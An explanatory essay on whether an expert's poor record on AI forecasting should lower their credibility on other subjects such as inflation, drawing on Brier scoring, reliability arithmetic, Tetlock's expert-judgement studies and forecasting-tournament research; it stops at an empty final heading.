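# Should Poor Judgement on AI Lower an Expert's Credibility on Other Subjects?

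## What is being asked, and how is an expert's judgement measured?

Economists, forecasters and commentators have made many public predictions about artificial intelligence, and some of the most respected have been badly wrong. Governments, research institutes and newspaper readers still rely on the same people for guidance on other subjects. Whether a poor record on AI is a reason for more caution depends on whether good judgement is a single ability that a person carries from subject to subject or a collection of separate skills.

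Suppose that in 2022 an economist told an interviewer it would be decades before an AI system won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, so the forecast was wrong by a wide margin. The economist, who studies prices and central banks, now advises a finance ministry on inflation. A domain is a set of questions that draw on the same knowledge, and AI capabilities and inflation are different domains. The ministry has to decide whether the olympiad forecast is a reason to discount the inflation advice, which means giving it less weight.

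### Discount, ignore, or discount in proportion

Some people would trust an expert less on other subjects after poor judgement on AI, because they see judgement as a single general ability and a failure on one subject as evidence about the others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and the dangers of AI, laid the foundations for this answer in the essay *The Correct Contrarian Cluster*. He proposed taking disputed questions whose answers are now beyond reasonable doubt and seeing what the people who got them right think about open questions. For example, to learn whether the economy will recover or crash, a pollster could ask a thousand economists about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics (which Yudkowsky considers plainly correct) and see whether those who firmly accept it give a different economic forecast from the rest. Many physicists reject many-worlds, so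 the poll might only identify the economists who agree with Yudkowsky. He himself thought such indirect evidence should be "spice, not meat".

The blogger Scott Alexander took up the idea at Slate Star Codex (2015) and called it the General Factor of Correctness, by analogy with general intelligence. Psychologists infer general intelligence because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Alexander asked whether people who turn out right on one controversy also turn out right on others more often than chance would predict. His example was the belief that people settled the Americas before the Clovis culture, once a fringe view and now considered probably true. He suggested, half joking, finding the economists who believed it when it was unpopular and investing where they advise. The finance ministry would be applying the same test in reverse if it trusted economists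 less because of their poor judgement on AI.

Alexander also saw problems with the test, and two of them matter for the economist. First, anyone who repeats the specialists' views will be right most of the time without showing any special ability, so only departures from expert consensus should count. If most AI specialists in 2022 shared the economist's doubts, the miss is mainly evidence about the specialists. Second, a general factor might exist only at the bottom of the scale. People who believe in Bigfoot and astrology are probably worse than average at economics too, but that would not show any link among people of ordinary good sense, and finance ministries rarely hire people with such beliefs.

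Others would ignore the olympiad remark because, in their view, expertise is local. A reader commenting on Alexander's post imagined a world-famous economist who has no idea how to prevent blackspot in roses, and concluded that this person's opinions on roses carry no more weight than the office cleaner's. By the same reasoning, being wrong about roses does not lower the economist's credibility in economics. Tyler Cowen, an economist, applied this principle to AI specialists in the 2023 column *AI Experts Aren't Always Right About AI*, which the Star Tribune carried. Cowen wrote that public-health officials had the dominant voice during the Covid-19 pandemic, although their training had taught them to put safety above everything else. He feared a repeat with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who had left Google and was warning of misinformation, mass unemployment and worse. Cowen heard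 no systematic weighing of costs and benefits from Hinton and other worried researchers. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for passing judgement in a field where one lacks competence. On the local view, the invented economist's 2022 remark was a minor case of this and does not count against their work in economics.

The proportional answer is to discount an expert's credibility on other subjects only as far as skill at judging AI carries over to them. The LessWrong contributor Cleo Scrolls reaches a similar view in *Gell-Mann checks*. Scrolls had a philosophy teacher whose lessons always seemed coherent until the teacher talked about nuclear power and plainly did not understand it. Scrolls first thought everything the teacher had ever said might be nonsense, but later decided that how well someone understands one subject is evidence about the rest only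 so far as they approach all subjects alike. The teacher had never tried to learn reactor physics the way one learns Hegel. Scrolls remained somewhat suspicious, though, because the teacher had failed to notice being confused before speaking confidently to a class, and may do the same with Hegel.

The economist's remark divides in the same way. Not knowing in 2022 how fast AI was improving is ignorance of one domain. Saying "decades" without noticing that ignorance is a habit, and the economist may bring it to inflation too. The other two answers are then the extremes, where everything or nothing carries over, and the dispute is largely about how much does.

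### Gell-Mann amnesia

Most people who know the argument for discounting know it through the novelist Michael Crichton. In the speech *Why Speculate*, Crichton (2002) described a reader who opens the newspaper to a story on a subject the reader knows well, such as physics for the physicist Murray Gell-Mann or show business for Crichton. The story is full of errors, and sometimes it reverses cause and effect, which Crichton called a "wet streets cause rain" story. The reader sighs, turns to the foreign news and believes it. Crichton named this lapse the Gell-Mann Amnesia effect, and admitted using the famous name to make himself and the effect sound more important.

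It is unclear how often newspapers are that bad. In *Is the Gell-Mann effect overrated?*, a writer with expert knowledge checked press coverage of research on Neanderthal genes and sleep. The popular articles were more accurate than the headline the scientist behind the research gave his own account of it.

Crichton supported the argument with the legal maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* (false in one thing, false in everything). Courts are less strict. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Credibility of Witnesses*, a model instruction for federal juries in the western United States, jurors may disbelieve everything from a witness who deliberately lied about something important, or keep the part they think true. The instruction treats ordinary mistakes separately, as something people often make, and the economist who sincerely expected AI to fail at olympiad problems had not lied. Crichton's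 own speech shows the problem with applying the maxim strictly. Towards the end he said that the world had warmed by just 0.3 °C in a hundred years, about half the figure that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had published the year before. An audience that followed the maxim would also have had to reject his worthwhile remarks on newspapers.

A better objection to Crichton is that different reporters write a newspaper's articles. The physics reporter and the Middle East correspondent have different sources and training. They share an editor and a deadline, so one's blunder is evidence about the other's work, but only weak evidence. This objection loses most of its force when the source is a single expert. The person who misjudged the olympiad also writes the inflation memo, with the same tendency to make strong statements and the same habits of checking them. The expert's remaining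 defence is a difference in effort. A newspaper, as Scrolls points out, claims to cover every subject with equal rigour. The economist made no such claim, and may have spent an afternoon on AI and thirty years on inflation.

### Scoring a forecast

Estimating how much skill carries over from one subject to another requires a way to measure skill. The usual evidence is an expert's track record, meaning past predictions checked against what happened. A prediction like "not for decades" is hard to score because it has no firm date and no probability. Meteorologists dealt with this problem long ago by attaching a probability to each forecast. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, then proposed a scoring method that forecasting tournaments still use.

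The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose two people forecast an event that then happens. The one who said 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and the one who said 10% scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. Squaring penalises large errors disproportionately. The second forecast was nine times as far from the outcome as the first, but its score is 81 times as high. Someone who says 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

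Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to say something other than what they thought, and his score achieves this. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is *p* and announces *q*. The expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The forecaster can't change *p*(1 − *p*), and (*q* − *p*)² is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so exaggeration and timidity both worsen the score on average.

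A good score can come from two different abilities, calibration and resolution. A calibrated forecaster's stated confidence matches the results, so it rains on about 70% of the days to which they give a 70% chance of rain. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. That forecaster lacks resolution, the ability to improve on the average rate by giving high odds to what happens and low odds to what does not. Meteorologists call a forecast that only repeats the average "climatology". The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an international group of weather scientists, notes in its guide that such a forecast has no sharpness, because it never predicts anything extreme.

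Brier's paper has a small example with real forecasts. It rained on three of ten occasions. Saying 30% each time would have scored 0.21, and the forecaster, who had put the odds up and down from one occasion to the next, scored a little under 0.10. (Brier printed 0.42 and 0.19, because he added the squared gap for "no rain" to the gap for "rain", which doubles every figure.)

Statisticians can separate the two abilities exactly. Kolassa gives an example with 64 forecasts, 30 of them for events that happened. Forecasting the average rate of 30 in 64 every time would have scored 0.249, where lower is better. The forecaster's imperfect calibration adds 0.012 to that score (two of the eight events given no chance happened), and resolution subtracts 0.061, for a final score of 0.199, allowing for rounding. An expert who hedges everything can therefore be well calibrated but of no use to a ministry,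 and one who overstates every claim may still be good at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

A Brier score depends only on the forecast and the outcome, and people can be wrong for good reasons. Readers of Alexander's post disagreed about the explorer Matthew Flinders, who wrote in 1814 that a continent around the South Pole had "no probability". One argued that Flinders had better grounds for his false belief than Aristotle had for his true one, because many voyages had pushed south and found only sea. Others replied that doubt was reasonable but a probability of zero was not. Brier scores partly support both sides. A contemporary who gave the continent a 20% chance would have scored 0.64, which is poor, but Flinders's zero scores 1, the worst possible. If the economist's "decades" meant a 2% chance of olympiad gold by the end of 2025, it scores 0.96, close to Flinders's score.

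### Four meanings of "poor judgement on AI"

Critics who complain of an expert's poor judgement on AI may mean any of four things, and these do not all imply the same thing about the expert.

The olympiad remark is a missed capability forecast, a wrong prediction of what AI systems will be able to do by a given date. In his blog post *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson, a highly regarded theoretical computer scientist, describes people on Twitter ridiculing him for a 2009 podcast in which he said that he knew of no principle to rule out superhuman AI and was radically uncertain how long it would take. His critics may fairly call that unhelpful, but it is hard to mark wrong because he expressed such wide uncertainty about the timing.

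An effect forecast is a prediction of what AI will do to growth, jobs or society, given its capabilities. Someone can predict capabilities well and effects badly. The journalist Dylan Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, credits Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, two analysts who follow AI closely, with very accurate predictions for 2025. Their mistakes were mostly in expecting AI companies to earn far less than they did. Matthews dismissed worries about AI in 2015 and now regrets it. He trusts the people who were early to the subject much more than he used to, but he still meets talk of 30% annual economic growth with "extreme skepticism".

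An expert can get a forecast of AI's effects wrong by misjudging either what AI will be able to do or what will follow from it. An economist who predicted few job losses because they expected AI to stay weak was wrong about AI's capabilities, which are outside economists' expertise. One who assumed AI would be strong and still misjudged its effect on jobs made a mistake in economics, which gives a ministry taking their advice on inflation much more reason for concern.

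An expert can also be wrong about what AI systems can do now, which takes no forecasting to judge. Dan Luu's *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* examines a widely cited critic of the AI industry and separates such errors from his failed predictions. Zitron wrote in December 2024 that generative AI products had been "trapped in amber for over a year", and in January 2026 that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago". Luu allows that people speak loosely, and that Zitron conceded limited improvement in mid-2026, but calls the claims obviously false when Zitron made them. Bad luck cannot excuse these errors, because anyone could have tried the systems at the time.

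Views on long-run risk are different again, because nobody can score them yet. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum objected to a post in which Yudkowsky treated humanity's death from AI as nearly certain and close at hand. The contributor thought the view was wrong and that readers gave it weight because of who held it. That may be so, but the time in which the catastrophe might happen has not run out. An economist's claim that the danger is negligible can't be scored yet either. A checker can already mark a missed forecast of AI's capabilities or effects, or a false statement about today's systems, as wrong. An estimate of the risk of catastrophe, high or low, does not yet belong in anyone's track record, however foolish it looks to people who disagree.

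## How far should one bad record lower trust elsewhere?

To discount the economist's inflation advice by the right amount, the finance ministry needs to know three things. The first is the reliability of the AI record, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects skill rather than luck. The second is the cross-domain correlation, which measures how closely people's true skill at judging AI tracks their true skill at judging inflation. It usually lies between 0 (no connection) and 1 (a perfect one). The third is how much direct evidence the ministry already has about the economist's work on inflation, because the more it has, the less the AI record should matter.

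### The updating rule

Suppose that skill in each domain follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of 0. The standard deviation measures how spread out people's skill is, and a person's standardised score is how many standard deviations they are above or below the average. About two people in three are within one standard deviation of the average, and only about one in forty-four is more than two below it.

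An AI score mixes skill with luck. If *r* is the reliability, then

score in AI = √*r* × skill in AI + √(1 − *r*) × luck

The square roots appear because the spreads of independent things add up in squares, and *r* + (1 − *r*) = 1 keeps the score on the same scale as skill. The correlation between the score and the skill behind it is then √*r*, so the best guess of someone's AI skill is √*r* times their score. The best guess of their skill in another domain is the cross-domain correlation, ρ, times their AI skill. Putting the two steps together, with AI as domain A and inflation as domain B:

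expected skill in B = ρ × √*r* × standardised score in A

Suppose the economist's AI score is 2 standard deviations below average, the reliability is 0.25 and the correlation between AI skill and inflation skill is 0.4. The ministry should multiply the score by the square root of the reliability, 0.5, because part of the apparent deficit is probably bad luck. This puts the economist's estimated AI skill at 1 standard deviation below average. Multiplying by 0.4 gives an expected deficit of 0.4 standard deviations on inflation. An AI score near the bottom 2% of the profession thus implies inflation skill at around the 34th percentile, compared with the 50th for an economist the ministry knew nothing about.

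Even when luck plays no part in an expert's bad record on AI, we should expect their judgement on other subjects to be closer to average, because the skills are imperfectly correlated. *Why the tails come apart* illustrates this with baseball. The speed of a pitch as it leaves the hand predicts its speed over the plate very well, yet the fastest pitches from the hand are not the fastest over the plate. Likewise, the profession's worst judge of AI is unlikely to be its worst judge of inflation, even if the two skills are closely correlated.

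### Adding what the ministry already knows

The calculation so far assumes the ministry knows nothing else about the economist. Suppose instead that it has years of the economist's inflation forecasts, with a reliability of 0.8, and that at face value they put the economist's skill 1 standard deviation above average. That 1 is in units of true skill, so the ministry should allow for luck by multiplying it by the full reliability, not its square root. On that record alone, it should estimate the economist's inflation skill at 0.80 standard deviations above average.

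The ministry combines the AI record with the inflation record by taking an average weighted by precision, which is 1 divided by the remaining variance (the standard deviation squared). After the AI record alone, the variance of the economist's possible inflation skill is 1 − ρ²*r*, or 0.96, so that estimate has a weight of 1.04. A reliability of 0.8 means that luck adds a variance of 0.25 to the inflation record, which gives it a weight of 4. The combined estimate is (1.04 × −0.4 + 4 × 1) ÷ 5.04, or about 0.71. The terrible AI score lowers the economist from roughly the 79th percentile to the 76th.

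| Cross-domain correlation | Estimated inflation skill from the AI record alone | Estimate with the inflation record added |
|---|---|---|
| No AI record | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | −0.10 | 0.78 |
| 0.4 | −0.40 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | −0.80 | 0.59 |

Even at a correlation of 0.8, which would make judgement almost a single ability, the economist's estimate is still well above average, but only because the inflation record is long. If that record were as thin as the AI record, with a reliability of 0.25, the same face-value score of +1 would support an estimate of only 0.25, and the AI score would lower it to −0.06. Many newspaper commentators have no scored record in any field, so the first column applies to them in full. The correlations in the table are illustrative, and researchers have estimated the actual correlation by scoring the same people in several fields.

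### How many forecasts separate skill from luck

The reliability of 0.25 also needs a defence. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) worked out how long a record must be before skill outweighs luck. On questions with truly even odds, a perfect forecaster always says 50% and gets a Brier score of 0.25 every time. A forecaster who is always ten points off says 40% or 60%, and gets 0.16 when the outcome they thought more likely happens and 0.36 when it does not, for an average of 0.26. The lack of skill therefore worsens the average score by 0.01 a question, while luck moves the score by 0.10 in either direction.

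The effect of luck on average scores shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions. After 100 questions it is still 0.01, as large as the skill gap, and the weaker forecaster beats the perfect one about 16% of the time. After 400 questions the chance is about 2%. MacKay won his mathematics department's first World Cup prediction tournament in 2010. His margin was 0.002 over a head of department who had been submitting the bookmakers' odds. He reckons that a winner needs a margin of about 0.02 to be almost certainly the best, so he concluded that he had probably been lucky.

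Simulations give similar results. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019), a forecaster whose typical error is 10 points has around a 75% chance of beating one whose typical error is 15 points over 100 questions. Aldous also simulated tournaments with 300 contestants, the best of them almost perfect. The winner was most often ranked around 100th in skill, because a few of the many slightly worse forecasters got lucky. Proving statistically that one forecaster is better would take even more questions. According to *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, a test on 100 questions detects even a fairly large gap in skill less than half the time.

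Real tournaments let researchers measure reliability directly, by splitting each person's questions into two halves and correlating the scores. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) did this for 515 people in the Good Judgment Project, a four-season tournament on world affairs. The two halves correlated at 0.74, although each contained only about 21 questions on average. Other correlations they report are lower. In a later competition, the correlation between two sets of questions was 0.36 among volunteers and 0.54 among people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and the Good Judgment Project's own leaderboard ranks correlated at 0.37 and 0.44 from one season to the next. They advise anyone with the resources to pose 100 or more questions that resolve within six to nine months and then pick the best people.

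The 0.74 is much higher than MacKay's arithmetic implies, probably partly because volunteers in an open tournament differ from each other by far more than ten points of error, so luck is less likely to obscure the differences. Reliability depends on who is being compared as well as on the number of questions, so a group of professional economists with similar training would need a longer record than a mixed crowd. The tournament forecasters could also revise their numbers for months, and the scoring counted every day's forecast.

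A reliability of 0.74 over 21 questions, taken at face value, implies about 0.12 for a single question and 0.25 for two or three. The 0.25 in the worked example might therefore be right for an economist known for two or three remarks about AI, but only if the remarks were as good as tournament questions. The olympiad remark was not as good, because nobody can score it without guessing at a probability.

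### Famous misses are a biased sample

The updating rule also assumes that nobody selected the forecasts based on whether they came true. Famous wrong forecasts about AI don't meet this condition, because critics find them by looking for people who were wrong. An economist known for one of them may also have said ten sensible things about AI that nobody quotes.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) showed in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that judging forecasters only on extreme outcomes can favour those who always predict extremes. They simulated 10,000 outcomes with a standard deviation of 1 and gave two forecasters all the available information, but one of them, the "extremist", added 2.5 to every forecast. Over all the outcomes, the extremist's average squared error was 6.96, compared with 0.67 for the other forecaster. Over only the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower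 error, 1.61 compared with 2.12.

Their real example is the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. An Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter for failing to warn the public, and sentenced each to six years in prison. The Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. Forecasting specialists still have to guard against the mistake. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) points to recent comparisons of weather models that count only cases where an extreme event occurred, so they don't penalise false alarms.

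AI has progressed much faster than most forecasts made in the 2010s predicted. A collection of quotations from that period will therefore make people who expect every technology to change the world look good, and people who are usually right to doubt such claims look bad. To identify these people, the ministry would have to check what they said about technologies that disappointed.

A single bold success is weak evidence for the same reason. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* uses a formal model, two laboratory experiments and forecasts by professionals to argue that correctly predicting an extreme event may even be a sign of poor judgement. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* describes Sung Won Sohn, one of the few economists in a *Wall Street Journal* survey to foresee a bout of high inflation. Sohn credited his forecast to a visit to a Californian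 jeans maker who could not keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the previous two periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

A wrong answer also reveals less about a person's competence when the question is hard. In *Who knows what?*, Mercier, Morin and colleagues model the chance of a correct answer as rising with the gap between a person's competence and the question's difficulty, then infer competence from the answer. On their model, if luck counts as much as competence, failing a question that 90% of people fail lowers the estimate of a person's competence by about 0.14 standard deviations, while failing one that only 10% fail lowers it by about 1.24. If competence in two subjects has a correlation of 0.4, the estimate for the other subject falls by about 0.06 standard deviations in the first case and 0.50 in the second.

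Mercier and colleagues found that people make such inferences fairly well from a single trivia answer, and better than simple rules of thumb would explain. But people know which trivia questions are hard. Judging in 2026 how hard it was in 2022 to foresee an AI system winning olympiad gold is much more difficult, because everyone now knows the answer. Alexander's point about expert consensus helps with this problem, because if nearly all informed people also missed it, the economist's standardised score on that question is close to average.

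### When ten misses count as one

Critics of an expert often list many wrong forecasts. An economist may have wrongly predicted that AI would fail at ten tasks, including olympiad problems, writing working software and legal research. If all ten predictions came from one belief, such as that language models can only repeat patterns from their training text, the list mostly consists of one mistake repeated.

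A standard formula says how much the repetition is worth. If each of *n* forecasts has an error of variance *s*², and any two errors have a correlation of *c*, then the average error has variance *s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)/*n*. An average of *m* unrelated errors has variance *s*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

*m* = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

so that *m* is the number of unrelated forecasts that would carry the same information. Ten misses with a correlation of 0.8 come to 10 ÷ 8.2, or about 1.2. A hundred such misses would come to about 1.25.

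Shared error greatly lowers reliability. If a single question has a reliability of 0.12, ten unrelated forecasts have a reliability of about 0.58, but ten that share much of their error have only about 0.14. For an AI score of −2 and a cross-domain correlation of 0.4, this drop in reliability reduces the expected deficit on inflation from 0.61 to 0.30.

The correlation in the formula should cover only what the errors share apart from general skill. If ten misses have different causes and share only the economist's habit of never checking anything, they count almost in full, because that habit is what the ministry wants to detect. The same correction applies to successes, so an enthusiast who was right ten times because of a single belief about computing power earns credit for little more than one success.

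Errors can be correlated across people as well as across questions. Aldous warns that contestants who judge the same incomplete evidence will tend to lean the same way on a given question. If ten economists were wrong because they all repeated the same sceptical article, the ministry has learned much less about economists than it would have from ten independent errors.

### Where the model can fail

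The rule treats every extra standard deviation of error as equally informative, so a score of −6 implies three times the deficit of a score of −2. This follows from the assumption that skill and luck are both normally distributed, and it can be badly wrong at the extremes. Cunningham (2024), in *Too Much Good News is Bad News*, explains that when luck has fatter tails than skill, meaning it produces more extreme values than a bell curve would, a very extreme result points to luck. For example, a 2% increase in sales in an online experiment is persuasive, but a 50% increase probably means something went wrong with the experiment. Cunningham traces the formal argument to a 1961 paper by the statistician Bruno de Finetti.

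A very bad score can lower the estimate of an expert's skill less than a moderately bad one. Suppose that luck has the same spread as skill for nine scores in ten, and that the tenth is affected by a freak disturbance with five times that spread. For example, the critic may have quoted the economist out of context, or the economist may have misunderstood the question or been joking. A score 2 below average, in units of the spread of skill, then lowers the estimate of skill by about 0.93, but a score 6 below average lowers it by only about 0.25, because a freak disturbance is a much more likely explanation for the lower score.

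*Inference from Extreme Failure in Organizations*, by Maslach, Liu and Denrell, found evidence of this outside forecasting. It examined 405 Formula One races between 1996 and 2012 and measured drivers' skill by their positions in Saturday's session. The drivers with the worst results on Sunday did not have the lowest expected skill, presumably because a crash or a broken engine can put a good driver last. Teams were still most likely to fire those drivers, unless the team had high status. In the accompanying experiments, people could learn that extreme failure is weak evidence about skill, but they were willing to hire the poor performers only after the researchers had primed them to feel powerful. A ministry might likewise drop an economist over a notorious AI forecast for fear of what others would think, even if it privately considered the forecast uninformative.

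Great success can mislead in the same way. *A normative theory of luck* (2023) uses *Billboard* chart data to show that musicians who reached the top 20 placed their next single between 40 and 45 on average, while those who had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best prospects. Word of mouth multiplies early luck. A mocked prediction may spread the same way, and if so, the most notorious forecast about AI need not come from the worst forecaster.

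The rule can also give an extreme miss too little weight if skill has the fatter tails, because a few people are hopeless at judging anything. In *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho saw signs that their scoring method told poor forecasters apart better than strong ones, though they noted that too few questions could have produced the same pattern. The size of a miss does not show whether the economist was careless, unlucky or misquoted. To find out, the ministry has to check the interview for what the economist was asked and what reasons they gave.

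## Do people who forecast well in one field forecast well in others?

The ministry's correlation of 0.4 is illustrative. Most research that could supply a real figure starts from *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock published almost 20 years of experts' scored predictions.

### Experts inside and outside their specialties

Tetlock's study ran from the mid-1980s to 2003. According to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, he asked 284 experts from politics, academia, business and journalism for predictions both inside and outside their areas of expertise. The programme puts the total at more than 82,000 predictions, while the Long Now Foundation (2007) counted 28,000. The totals probably differ because each question had three possible outcomes and Tetlock asked for the odds of each, so 28,000 answers would produce about 84,000 numbers.

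Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, gives an example in which the expert divided ten points among three ranges for a country's economic growth: less than 1.75%, 1.75% to 3.25%, and more than 3.25%. Tetlock then scored everyone on calibration and on resolution, which he called discrimination.

The experts typically had a doctorate and 12 years of experience, but they barely beat a strategy of giving every outcome a one-in-three chance. They did worse than a simple rule that the recent past would continue, and much worse than more sophisticated statistical models. They did far better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates, though, so some knowledge helps. Collins reports that the economist Bryan Caplan thinks the book treats experts too harshly. He argues that the questions were hard and offered only sensible answers, so experts got no credit for ruling out absurd ones, such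 as an economy growing by a million per cent.

Experts in Tetlock's study predicted about as well outside their specialties as inside them. Tetlock concluded that knowledge stops improving predictions "disconcertingly quickly". In a passage from his book quoted in Menand's *Everybody's an Expert*, he saw no reason to expect leading academics, including economists, to read an emerging situation better than an attentive newspaper reader.

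The ministry needs to know whether the experts who forecast badly outside their specialty also forecast badly within it. The finding that specialists as a group gained little in their own specialty doesn't show this, because it is about averages. Atanasov and Himmelstein report, from Tetlock's book, that the correlation between experts' performance in their own specialty and on other subjects was 0.39 for calibration and 0.31 for resolution. Comparable figures are rare because most tournaments mix their topics together.

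Luck lowers such correlations, so the correlation between people's true skills, ρ, must be higher than the observed one. If both records have a reliability of *r*, the observed correlation is ρ × *r*, so dividing it by *r* gives ρ. Tetlock also found that experts' resolution on short-term questions correlated at 0.44 with their resolution on long-term ones. That correlation can't exceed the records' reliability, so if all these records were about equally noisy, 0.44 is a rough minimum for *r*. For resolution, the observed correlation was 0.31, so ρ lies between 0.31, if luck played no part, and 0.31 ÷ 0.44, or about 0.70. With the reliability of 0.74 that Atanasov and Himmelstein found in the Good Judgment Project, ρ would be about 0.42.

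The ministry's 0.4 is within that range. But Tetlock's experts were forecasting on subjects like the politics of different regions, which are much more alike than AI and inflation.

### Foxes and hedgehogs

Tetlock thought the differences between experts came from how they reasoned. He called those who explain events with a single idea hedgehogs, and those who combine many ideas and distrust big ones foxes. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, an interview for Knowledge at Wharton, he described libertarian, socialist and environmentalist hedgehogs. His claim is about a general style of thinking, so if he is right, a hedgehog economist will think like a hedgehog about both AI and inflation.

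Foxes scored better on both calibration and resolution. According to *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, the best foxes' predictions explained 20% of the variance in outcomes, and the worst hedgehogs' explained less than 7%. Part of the reason seems to be that foxes revised their views more after surprises. Collins reports that foxes changed their minds about 59% as much as their own earlier odds required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs, and some hedgehogs moved in the wrong direction. Foxes were also less likely to misremember their old forecasts as better than they were.

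Foxes predicted better in their own fields than outside them, while hedgehogs predicted worse, perhaps because knowing more gave them more ways to defend their idea. This may be why specialists gained so little from their expertise on average. If the ministry's economist is a hedgehog, the inflation advice could be worse than the ministry would expect from a poor AI forecast. Consulting a panel would reduce the damage, because the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes', since the extreme errors partly cancelled.

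Foxes did worse than hedgehogs at one of Tetlock's tasks. He asked experts to split a question, such as whether Canada would break up, into many detailed scenarios and give a probability for each. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but they added up to 1.58 on average and to 2.09 for the foxes, presumably because people who can imagine many possibilities find all of them plausible. Even after the foxes adjusted their probabilities to add up to 1, their forecasts were no better than the hedgehogs'.

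Support for the theory has since weakened. Tetlock found a correlation of about 0.3 between foxiness and calibration. In the Good Judgment Project, the correlation between foxiness and overall accuracy was only 0.09, which is hard to tell from zero. The two studies used different measures of success, and committed hedgehogs may be less likely to volunteer for a tournament that scores them.

How forecasters write is another possible sign of a general style. Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, analysed the reasons that 2,284 people gave for their predictions on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The 500 most accurate expressed more uncertainty than the 500 least accurate, cited outside sources more often and wrote more about the past. The researchers also studied financial analysts' forecasts of company earnings, where writing about the past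 was still a good sign but uncertain language went with worse accuracy. These findings may not conflict, because the first comparison was between people and the second was between forecasts by the same analyst, who may hedge more about companies that are hard to predict. Still, the ministry can't use hedged language as a test of good judgement in every field.

### Did the superforecasters stay ahead?

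In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, launched forecasting tournaments much larger than Tetlock's, and his team entered as the Good Judgment Project. Over four seasons the project asked its forecasters 481 questions, half of which closed within 81 days. At the end of a season, the organisers invited the most accurate 2% of each experimental group to be superforecasters in the next. They selected on accuracy alone, so superforecasters could come from any profession.

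Luck helps people top a ranking, so we should expect some decline. If the season-to-season correlations of 0.37 and 0.44 applied to the top 2%, their average score the next season would be around the 82nd to 86th percentile.

The superforecasters did much better than that. In their book *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the group extended its lead, and that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. However, the organisers had put them in teams with other superforecasters, where they could share research and criticise each other's reasoning. It is therefore unclear how much of their lasting lead came from selection and how much from good working conditions.

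The questions covered too many topics for anyone to be a specialist in all of them. The list fills more than twenty pages of the supplement to *Confidence Calibration in a Multi-Year Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2016). Forecasters had to predict elections, conflicts and market prices, among other things, and one question was whether investigators would find unusual levels of polonium in the remains of Yasser Arafat.

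But a high average over many topics does not prove that a forecaster was equally skilled in all of them. Someone excellent on elections and mediocre on exchange rates could still have reached the top 2%. The correlation of 0.74 between two halves of a person's questions shows that forecasters' overall skill was stable, but not that it carried over between topics, because Atanasov and Himmelstein split the questions at random and both halves contained the same mixture of topics. To measure carry-over, they would have had to split the questions by topic, with elections in one half and exchange rates in the other.

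### Past accuracy, intelligence and effort

If forecasting skill were mostly intelligence, it should carry over to almost any subject. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) tested how well intelligence and past results predict later accuracy, using data from IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition. The first season had 326 volunteers and 188 questions, and the second had 547 paid participants and 398 questions.

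Intelligence helped modestly. Among the volunteers, a combined score from four reasoning tests correlated with accuracy at 0.20 to 0.22, depending on how the researchers measured accuracy. Among the paid participants, the two tests of number skills correlated with accuracy at 0.23 to 0.30. Past accuracy was a much better predictor, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.40 in the first season and 0.54 to 0.66 in the second.

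After only about 20 resolved questions, the volunteers' forecasting records were more informative than all their test results. On a final set of questions, the tests alone correlated with accuracy at 0.22, the forecasting record alone at 0.41, and the two together at 0.39, so the tests added nothing once there was a record. A ministry with a decent file of the economist's inflation forecasts should therefore give little weight to the economist's general cleverness.

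Knowledge of politics also had little effect, with a correlation of about 0.1, but the quiz that measured it was unreliable. People's answers to some questions hardly predicted their answers to others, which would hide any benefit of knowledge.

Effort mattered more than might be expected. In the first season, until about 40 questions had resolved, the best predictor of a volunteer's later accuracy was how many forecasts they had made, which partly reflects how often they revised. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) had earlier reported similar results from the Good Judgment Project, where accuracy had a correlation of 0.49 with how often people updated and 0.30 with time spent deliberating. So some of the skill that carries over between topics in a tournament is a willingness to keep working on questions. If the economist has shown this willingness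 only on inflation, their AI record is weaker evidence about their inflation advice than a tournament correlation would imply.

### A one-hour test

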